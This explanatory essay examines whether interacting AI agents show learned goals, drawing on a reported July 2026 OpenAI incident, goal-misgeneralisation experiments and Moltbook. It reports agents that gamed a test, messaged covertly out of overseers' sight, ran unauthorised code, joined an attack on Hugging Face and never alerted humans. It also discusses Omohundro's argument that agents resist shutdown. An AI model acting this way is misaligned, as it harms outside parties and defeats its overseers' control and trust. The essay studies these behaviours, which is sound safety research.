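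Work on single models suggests the same. According to Ko and Geiping, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the usual assistant character. Models drift along it in long conversations, especially when they discuss the model itself. If the assistant character weakens over many turns, the model's later behavior would depend on whatever else it learned in training.

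Newer models are harder to interpret because people have written a great deal about the spiritual bliss pattern since May 2025. A model trained on that text could have learned to imitate the pattern or to avoid it. Anthropic may also have trained against it, deliberately or as a side effect of discouraging flattery. The pattern's disappearance from the 4.5 generation onwards therefore doesn't show which of the four explanations was right about Opus 4. A recurring topic also doesn't establish whether a model has a lasting drive to discuss it.

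Anthropic tested Mythos Preview at scale with the closest thing to a scripted partner, a user who types only "hi", over and over. The model's replies were confused for about seven turns. It then wrote serial stories for 50 to 100 turns, with recurring animals and a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter", before its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi". Neither the storytelling nor the shrinking replies required a second model.

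Given the same treatment, Claude Opus 4 replied with a fun fact about each number as the count went up. Anthropic describes this as a one-off test, so it would need repeating over many conversations. But if Opus 4 reliably produces trivia with a bland partner and Sanskrit with a copy of itself, then the copy's replies help cause the Sanskrit, even though they come from the same weights.

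## How over a thousand agents came to share a project in July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents settled on a lasting project together, which chatbots left to talk without a task had not done. The agents had tools, a shared record and a test to pass.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. They were trying to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find information that would help.

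*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

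### A request for help

The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent decided that its task was impossible and left a note for any others that might be around. The note ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which would mean little to an outsider, but other agents seemed to understand such notes at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks.

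Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The founder's note had given many of them the idea of messaging, but the founder apparently thought the others had come up with it independently.

Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular. So more than one agent thought of leaving messages, and copying mainly explains why so many agents ended up on the same board.

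### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

As the board filled up, the list of messages became unwieldy. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a separate folder for messages addressed to it, and announced it on the board. Nobody wrote to that mailbox. About five hours later another agent had the same problem and found the same solution, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. This time a partner with the same task began to use the mailbox and made one of its own. Later that day an agent inspected another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it had appeared and copied the idea. The copying agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

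Copies of one model that face the same problem might well come up with the same solution independently, especially one as familiar as an inbox. Agents also adopted what they saw others use, as in the naming game, and this copying is better evidence that interaction mattered. Unlike an arbitrary name, though, a mailbox reduces how much its owner has to read.

Agents also needed ways to avoid damaging one another's work. They wrote HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a shared file or job its "owner". In one case, a file that a whole team depended on disappeared while its owner, B, was not responding. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody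 objected. When B returned, it thanked D and held off making changes.

D could have acted immediately, so the rule seems to have affected its behavior. Other agents took the rules less seriously. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent complains that others "ignored our pause requests".

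The most technical convention was signing messages cryptographically. Any agent could post under any name, and on the morning of 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action by mistake. Soon afterwards an agent began to sign its messages. It published one key and kept a matching key secret, so that others could check whether later messages came from the same source. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

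A later set of agents found the board after 13 July and picked up signing from the first group. This is a small example of newcomers inheriting a technique, though the investigators did not study it further. The agents had to get one another to use all of these devices, but they did not need to invent them, because software engineers already use them.

### Coordinators

About ten hours after the founder's first note, an agent with the same task and a much larger compute budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder, whose own budget was running low, sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer treated the founder as a predecessor and began to divide up the work, though nobody had appointed it leader.

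While this successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a "sprawling hierarchy", which fits the chains of delegation but suggests more control than any one agent had. Nine tenths of the assignments came from others, and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

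Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by then or stopped soon after, and the attack faded. It is hard to tell whether it faded because the coordinators were gone or because the group had far fewer members.

### Agents that risked their own task

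Some of the group's experiments could wreck the run of the agent that carried them out, leaving it unable to pass its own test. The successor assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One volunteer received permission to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath". Another tried to delay, and a peer pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its gut was against the idea, "yet continuity and fairness says go". Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

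This looks like strong altruism, but many of the volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of passing its own test, which it will lose if it volunteers. The experiment would raise the chances of *n* peers by *q* each, and the agent gives a peer's success a weight *w* compared with its own. Volunteering makes sense if

*w* × *n* × *q* > *p*.

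If the experiment would raise the chances of 200 peers by one percentage point each, the left side is 2*w*. An agent with an even chance of passing would have to value a peer's success at more than a quarter of its own, but an agent whose chance had fallen to 2% would only have to value it at more than a hundredth. One volunteer reasoned this way: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before it finished, because it judged the danger to its task too great. So most of these sacrifices are evidence of some regard for other agents, but not necessarily much.

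### The reasons they gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during the peak hour for joining. An agent could have several. These were among the most common:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how OpenAI graded the test, or access to the grader | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
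| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Agents cited usefulness as a reason for the attack much more often than helping peers, though many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting. They helped peers more often than they cited it as a reason. They usually shared what they found even when it did nothing for their own task, and the investigators noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing.

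Peers also influenced what an agent was willing to do. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when a peer posted GO with a six-minute deadline. Peers could also restrain an agent. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the plan when a peer vetoed it as social engineering. A few agents refused to join, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

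### Whether the aim was new

Many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. There they took up a larger project, which was to find a general method that would work for everyone. This project was new compared with what an agent would have done alone, because a lone agent would have had little reason to look for a method that worked on other agents' tasks, and some of the experiments needed volunteers.

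It still looks mostly like an instrumental goal. The successor hoped that the attack would turn up something that it could use for its own task. When the agents it had sent to look found nothing, it seemed to lose interest, as one would expect if the attack was only a means. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.)

Some behaviour fits this explanation less well. One agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". According to OpenAI, some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and collected access and login details for the group. Bostrom expected agents with very different final goals to seek resources of this sort. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. But an agent can adopt a goal by accepting an assignment from another agent, much as it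 would accept one from a user, so the phrase doesn't show that any agent came to value the group for its own sake.

There are at least three other explanations for the shared project, and all of them probably contributed.

One reason the agents came to share a project was the test itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Hundreds of agents had the same problem and no honest way to solve it, which was enough to give them a common aim before they communicated.

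Training is another likely cause. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. As early as 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. Training reinforced more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, which became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI erased the first message board in early July, but the model kept what it had learned, and agents running on it built a new board within days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that the agents worked together, because collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry.

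The agents were also very alike. About 95% of those involved ran on one internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. More than 90% of the agents already on the board joined the attack once it was under way. That rate is a fairly precise measure of one model's tendency to join, but as evidence about what AI agents in general would do, it is closer to a single case than to hundreds.

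To separate these causes, researchers would have to change them one at a time, by giving the agents solvable tasks, using a model with no training in collaboration, or mixing in models from other developers. They could also usefully compare the group with a single agent that has the same total budget and access to its own old notes. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would not have reached alone, but they acknowledge that they would need experiments to be sure.

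### What the investigators could check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, and they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts are less informative about agents that never used the board, because OpenAI chose nearly all the transcripts by searching for signs of the board.

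The investigators' evidence about motives is weaker. The three of them had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They didn't have time to check the labels for the 100 agents in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drove its choice.

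OpenAI had shut down the main model, so nobody could test it again in the same situation. The company could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators' remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the explanation of that relies on OpenAI's own account.

### Worse results without a new goal

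The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. One decided that reporting exposed login details was not its task. In a similar pattern that psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, people are less likely to deal with a problem when others could. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this effect makes teams of AI agents less safe than a single agent.

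In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. With 28 cases among the 100 test patients, it would have to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 would cost $500 each, bringing the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders that ran on the same model.

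The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, so more capable models do not always have larger gaps.

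Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues then adjusted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. This cut the difference to 4 points, so the three behaviours account for about 84% of it. The adjustment is statistical, and it explained much less of the gap for the recommender, but changing the teams themselves produced evidence for the same explanation. Putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and adding a written safety specification brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. Group chat and mutual review did not do so reliably.

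Each coder in these teams kept to its own part of the program, and often nobody checked the whole, so the teams could miss sick patients without having acquired a goal of doing so. Something similar may explain why no agent raised the alarm in July, but it can't explain the attack, in which agents went far beyond their assigned work. The July coordinators also suggest that the remedy of giving one agent authority over a whole project helps only if that agent is pursuing the right goal.

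*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, serving different users who had to share something such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, with a single coordinator that served everyone. On the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose members could exchange messages, and 7% as a team whose members could not. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took any action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. In July, by contrast, more agents joined in as the attack grew.

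Some of the failures occurred because an agent hadn't read its messages, which doesn't require a hostile or selfish goal. When agents had to place a group order or booking, one user's special request reached the agent that completed the transaction in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read the request in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran the task without the rule.

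Similar agents can also get in one another's way without exchanging messages. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had to place a job with one of two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. It reports that when the agents all saw the same record of a success, all nine chose the larger option in every one of 24 trials, so they completed six jobs each time instead of the possible eight.

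Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found the same problem in traffic. They gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take, then added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the average journey took 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people.

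## What interaction can show about learned drives

The traffic jam in that experiment was no agent's goal, although every agent on the crowded road helped to cause it. People are less careful when the agents talk. If two chatbots keep returning to cosmic unity, or hundreds of agents take up a project that their developer never gave them, it is tempting to conclude that they want something. The argument usually runs as follows:

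1. Nobody assigned the behaviour.
2. The behaviour recurs across many conversations or runs.
3. So it expresses a lasting disposition of the model.
4. So the model has the corresponding goal.

If this worked, letting AI systems interact would be an easy way to discover their learned drives, which are lasting tendencies, acquired in training, to bring about certain outcomes. The argument can fail at every step, though more of the steps hold for some behaviours than for others.

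### Unassigned and recurring behaviour

A prompt can imply a task it doesn't state. The model in *Absolute Zero* that wrote about outsmarting humans, for example, had instructions to write a baffling puzzle. Even an open invitation influences what a model writes about. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) sent Claude Opus 4 three short invitations 100 times each, with no second model in the conversation. Another Claude model then picked five keywords from each reply. When the prompt asked what Opus 4 would most like to talk about or work on "if you could select anything", the keyword "consciousness" came up 74 times. When the prompt said "Please feel free to talk about anything you want", the most common keywords were "liminal" and "spaces", and "consciousness" was not in the top ten.

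Asking a model what it would most like is partly asking about the model itself, so answers about minds are to be expected. The result also favours the amplification view of the bliss conversations, since Opus 4 already leaned towards the topic those conversations start with when it had no partner.

A behaviour can recur because the model keeps meeting the same partner. Two hundred conversations between copies of Opus 4 test only one pairing, and the same model answered a user who typed only "hi" with trivia about numbers. But *Claude Finds God* offers decent evidence of a lasting disposition, at least when the model talks to itself. Bowman, who appears in it with Fish, a fellow Anthropic researcher, wrote prompts meant to steer copies of Claude towards the dark prophecies that people had drawn from it online. He got almost none of that, and the bliss kept appearing instead. Copies that began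 with an ordinary subject would reach a natural stopping point, thank each other and then drift into bliss too.

### Talking about something and wanting it

A novelist who puts a murder in every book has a lasting disposition to write about murder, but this doesn't imply a drive to commit one. A model can likewise have a lasting disposition to write about an act without a drive to carry it out, even when it has tools and can act. Bowman describes a test in which Claude found blatant wrongdoing in an inbox, packed up the evidence and emailed it to an obviously made-up address for an "investigative reporter". An agent trying to expose the wrongdoing would have looked for an address that worked. Bowman writes that "Models know better!" and thinks Claude was doing something closer to writing a science fiction story.

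Fish suggests asking how persistent a model's character is and how well it predicts what the system does in the world. More specifically, it becomes reasonable to call a disposition a goal when it has these features:

- It persists across settings, including ones that share no wording or subject with the first.
- The agent finds new means when someone blocks the old ones.
- The agent accepts costs for it, in something that otherwise matters to the agent.

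A model that wants to keep its conversations going should prolong a chat about tax forms as well as one about consciousness, ask a new question when its partner says goodbye, and give up something to continue. The copies of Claude Mythos Preview that exchanged emoji for many turns fail this test, because they had been trying to end the conversation.

### The intentional stance

These features matter because knowing a system's goal can help an observer predict what it will do. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to make such predictions. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics, and one taking the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and goals and works out what it would be rational for it to do. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move from its circuits,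 but assuming that it wants to win works fairly well. Assuming that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees adds little to what an observer could predict from its wiring diagram.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a mathematical test in the same spirit. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a program takes through a small grid:

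- Agent: the program is heading for some goal *R*. The probability of the path is p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand.
- Device: the program follows some fixed rule *d* that has no goal behind it. The probability is p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

Let p_agent and p_device be the probabilities of a program's behaviour if it is an agent and if it is a device. If both explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability that the program is an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). One program had learned to reach a certain square and kept heading there after the researchers moved the goal. Its path was about eight million times as likely if it was an agent as if it was a device. Another program had only memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The probability that it was an agent was under 7%.

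So a program can clearly have a goal, but the wrong one. But the method needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for squares on a grid but infeasible for a chatbot. Langosco and colleagues add that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the framework, so researchers can't yet use it to determine whether a group has a goal.

### Coins, walls and keys

A well-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

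In training, the goals "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the end wall" all predict the same behaviour. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "go right" was the better description. Yet the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Different parts of one small network can evidently correspond to different goals, so it is risky to describe a much larger network as having a single goal.

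Success rates alone would have been misleading. In later work on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, not that it was interested in coins. More varied training helps a good deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the first team's agents, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

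A model that has worked only with copies of itself is in a similar position to the first coin agent. The goals "help my partner", "help copies of me" and "do what the last message suggests" may all have earned it the same reward, and only testing it with an unfamiliar partner will distinguish them.

Another of their games shows how a means can turn into something like an end. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

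This is about the clearest small example of a learned drive, and it arose without a second agent. OpenAI's July 2026 agents could have acquired a habit of messaging one another in the same way, since training had reinforced such messages when they were useful. Their behaviour in July can't show whether they did, because the messages were still useful then.

### Drives that any goal would produce

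In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "drive" for something that an agent need not learn at all. His drives are tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in sufficiently advanced systems, whatever their goals. One of his examples is a robot that wants only to win at chess:

1. The robot chooses actions according to how much chess it expects to win.
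2. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games.
3. More computing power, and more money to buy it, would help it win.
4. If someone changed its goal, it would stop trying to win.

The robot therefore has reasons to resist being switched off, to gather resources and to protect its goal from change, unless its designers prevent this.

Bostrom's later argument about instrumental goals builds on this one. If 95% of possible final goals would lead a capable agent to collect login details, seeing it collect them rules out only the other 5%.

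Omohundro's argument also assumes an agent that already has a goal and plans how to reach it, so it can't show that a chatbot has one. A model that writes that it fears deletion may be planning, or it may be continuing the sort of story in which machines say such things. Anthropic found self-preservation largely absent as a motive in its interviews with Claude Mythos 5.1, but this is also weak evidence, because the argument concerns what an agent does when a shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal, and an interview involves no such conflict.

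### Religions and manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook is the hardest case for the four-step argument because its agents seemed to do so much that no one had assigned. Besides the manifestos and the crustacean-themed religion, Crustafarianism, the agents posted about their consciousness and a secret language. The platform eventually registered over two million agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the interaction loop.

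That description is too generous. Li recounts that security researchers traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent. Many owners also gave their agents something close to a task. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints a sample set of Moltbook rules that grants an agent "FULL autonomy" and then tells it to start conversations, express opinions and "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent." An agent that announces a new movement under those rules is doing roughly what its owner asked.

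Li looked up the first account to post about each theme and compared how common the theme was before and after the 44-hour shutdown:

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| A secret language | Unknown | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
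| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 0.43% | 0.06% |

The phrase "my human" came from the platform's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The manifestos barely meet the second premise, since they never reached one post in 200.

Li reads the declines as a sign that people had been keeping the themes alive. That may be right, but every theme declined, as one would also expect if the novelty wore off or advertising crowded out other posts. Li also gives conflicting accounts of which agents came back first after the shutdown. In one place, Li says it was people's agents, because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In another, Li says the automatic agents resumed first, to explain why the share of regular posters rose from 9.2% to 47.9% after the restart. The shutdown therefore supports the timing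 method less than it seems to. The case against a spontaneous religion is still fairly good, but it rests more on the instructions and the open back door than on the timing evidence.

The agents don't seem to have influenced one another much. Of 68,207 links in which one agent commented on another's post, only 371 pairs of agents commented on each other's posts. Li puts that at 1.09%, against 20% to 30% in human networks. The characteristics of an opening post also faded within about one reply, the reverse of what happened between copies of Claude, though only 267 threads were deep enough to measure. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the exchanges were a superficial imitation of human ones or agents have a social life that looks very different from ours. The second is possible, but nobody has said what would count as evidence for it.

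*Form Without Function* (2026) divides the behaviour more usefully, by whether it changed when the platform changed its strict rules. The amount of posting, commenting and spam changed overnight, so instructions were driving it. The flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and sameness of the agents' identities did not change, which points to the models themselves. The talk of consciousness probably also comes partly from the models, given how readily Opus 4 raised the subject alone. Moltbook therefore does contain lasting dispositions, but the best-supported ones are matters of style rather than goals.

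### Measuring what models prefer

A more direct approach is to offer models choices. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose when their choices have consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles they state with their decisions in concrete scenarios.

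Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made the strongest case for coherent preferences in 2025. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, and fitted a scale of utilities to the answers. In the standard version of this method, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one unit higher and both variances are ½, the model should choose A 84% of the time. The fit was good, and better for more capable models. It also survived translation, rephrasing and reordering of the options.

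Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that none of those changes gives the model a different task. They put the same kind of choice inside tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Across five models, the order of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A model that valued one life in some region as much as ten in another might value it as much as 25, or four, when given a different writing task. In a related test with rankings of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama model the least.

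Models nearly always work inside some task, so a preference that changes with the task is a poor guide to what they will do. This holds even if a model choosing what to put in a Reddit post is guessing what a Reddit user would say, in which case the choice may not show what the model itself prefers, if it prefers anything.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from standard one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Both estimates were higher when based on the questions. A model's answers about cooperation may therefore overstate how much it will cooperate with another agent.

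### Choices with costs

If a model wants an outcome, it might work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's preferences, which predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know the outcome compared work done for outcomes the model ranked high with work done for outcomes it ranked low.

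| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% |

A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they had room to do better. They also responded to who the sponsor was, since they did worse work for harmful causes. Their own rankings made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Perhaps they didn't treat the prize as real, or perhaps they always work about equally hard unless someone asks for more. Either way, a consistent ranking is not enough to show that a model has a goal.

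Tagliabue and Dung got more encouraging results by charging for access. Claude models explored four rooms of letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, another had harsh criticism of the model, and the others had coding problems and dull chores. In one condition, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost 2. In another, entering the criticism room earned the model 20 coins and entering the favourite room earned it 2. Each cell gives the average number of letters read on favourite topics, then the average number of critical letters read.

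| Model | No coins | Rooms cost coins | Rooms pay coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 kept its favourite room even at ten times the price. But paying required little sacrifice, because the models received 200 free coins, could stay in a room after paying once, and had nothing else to spend coins on. The researchers acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend. Each condition also had only ten sessions.

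Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the highest-paying room until it had collected about 1,150 coins on average. A system that announces rewards looks like a game, and people collect coins in games. This is a simpler explanation than the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro predicted, which someone who saw only those transcripts might report.

Anthropic has its models choose between being helpful and measures for their own benefit, such as learning about harmful mistakes they have made. Mythos 5.1 chose its own benefit in 25% of these trades and Claude Opus 5 in 41%, but recent models almost never did so when it would cause real harm. Anthropic says that character, tone and awareness of the test could all affect these results, and that it can't yet separate their effects.

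### A practical test

Suppose a model seems to have a drive to recruit other agents into shared projects. A researcher could give it a dull job that it can finish alone, such as sorting invoices, along with a mailbox, and count the runs in which it tries to recruit someone. The definition of "recruit" should be fixed before anyone reads the transcripts, because it is easy to find a theme afterwards. The researcher would then change one thing at a time:

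1. **Test each agent alone.** Replace the partner with a script that sends bland replies for the same number of turns. If the model recruits in 60% of runs with a partner and 55% with the script, the partner adds about five points.
2. **Swap partners.** Pair the model with a copy, then with models from other developers. A disposition of the model should follow it from partner to partner. If it appears only between copies, it depends on the pairing.
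3. **Vary the prompts.** Use several plain wordings and several jobs, and remove phrases such as "take initiative".
4. **Compare the base model with the post-trained one.** The base model has only been through pretraining and needs a sample transcript to continue. If it recruits just as often, post-training is probably not the source.
5. **Offer an exit.** Let the model end the exchange at any time without a penalty. Copies of Opus 4 usually left before the bliss began, and a model that leaves before recruiting anyone was perhaps only filling the time.
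6. **Charge a cost.** Make each recruiting message use up part of the budget for sorting invoices, and raise the price in steps. The researcher also has to check that the model economises on other things, since a model that ignores every price may simply not have noticed them.
7. **Block the usual route.** Close the mailbox but leave a shared notes file open, and see whether the model switches to it.

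Ten runs per condition would be far too few. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions with *n* runs each is √(0.5/*n*), which is 22 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with 200. A real difference of 15 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance with ten runs per condition but fairly clear with 200.

A model that passed all of these tests would have a goal in Dennett's sense, but recruiting might still be a means to getting the invoices done. The researcher could check by having someone else finish the invoices. If the model kept recruiting after that, it would be behaving like the agent that kept collecting keys.
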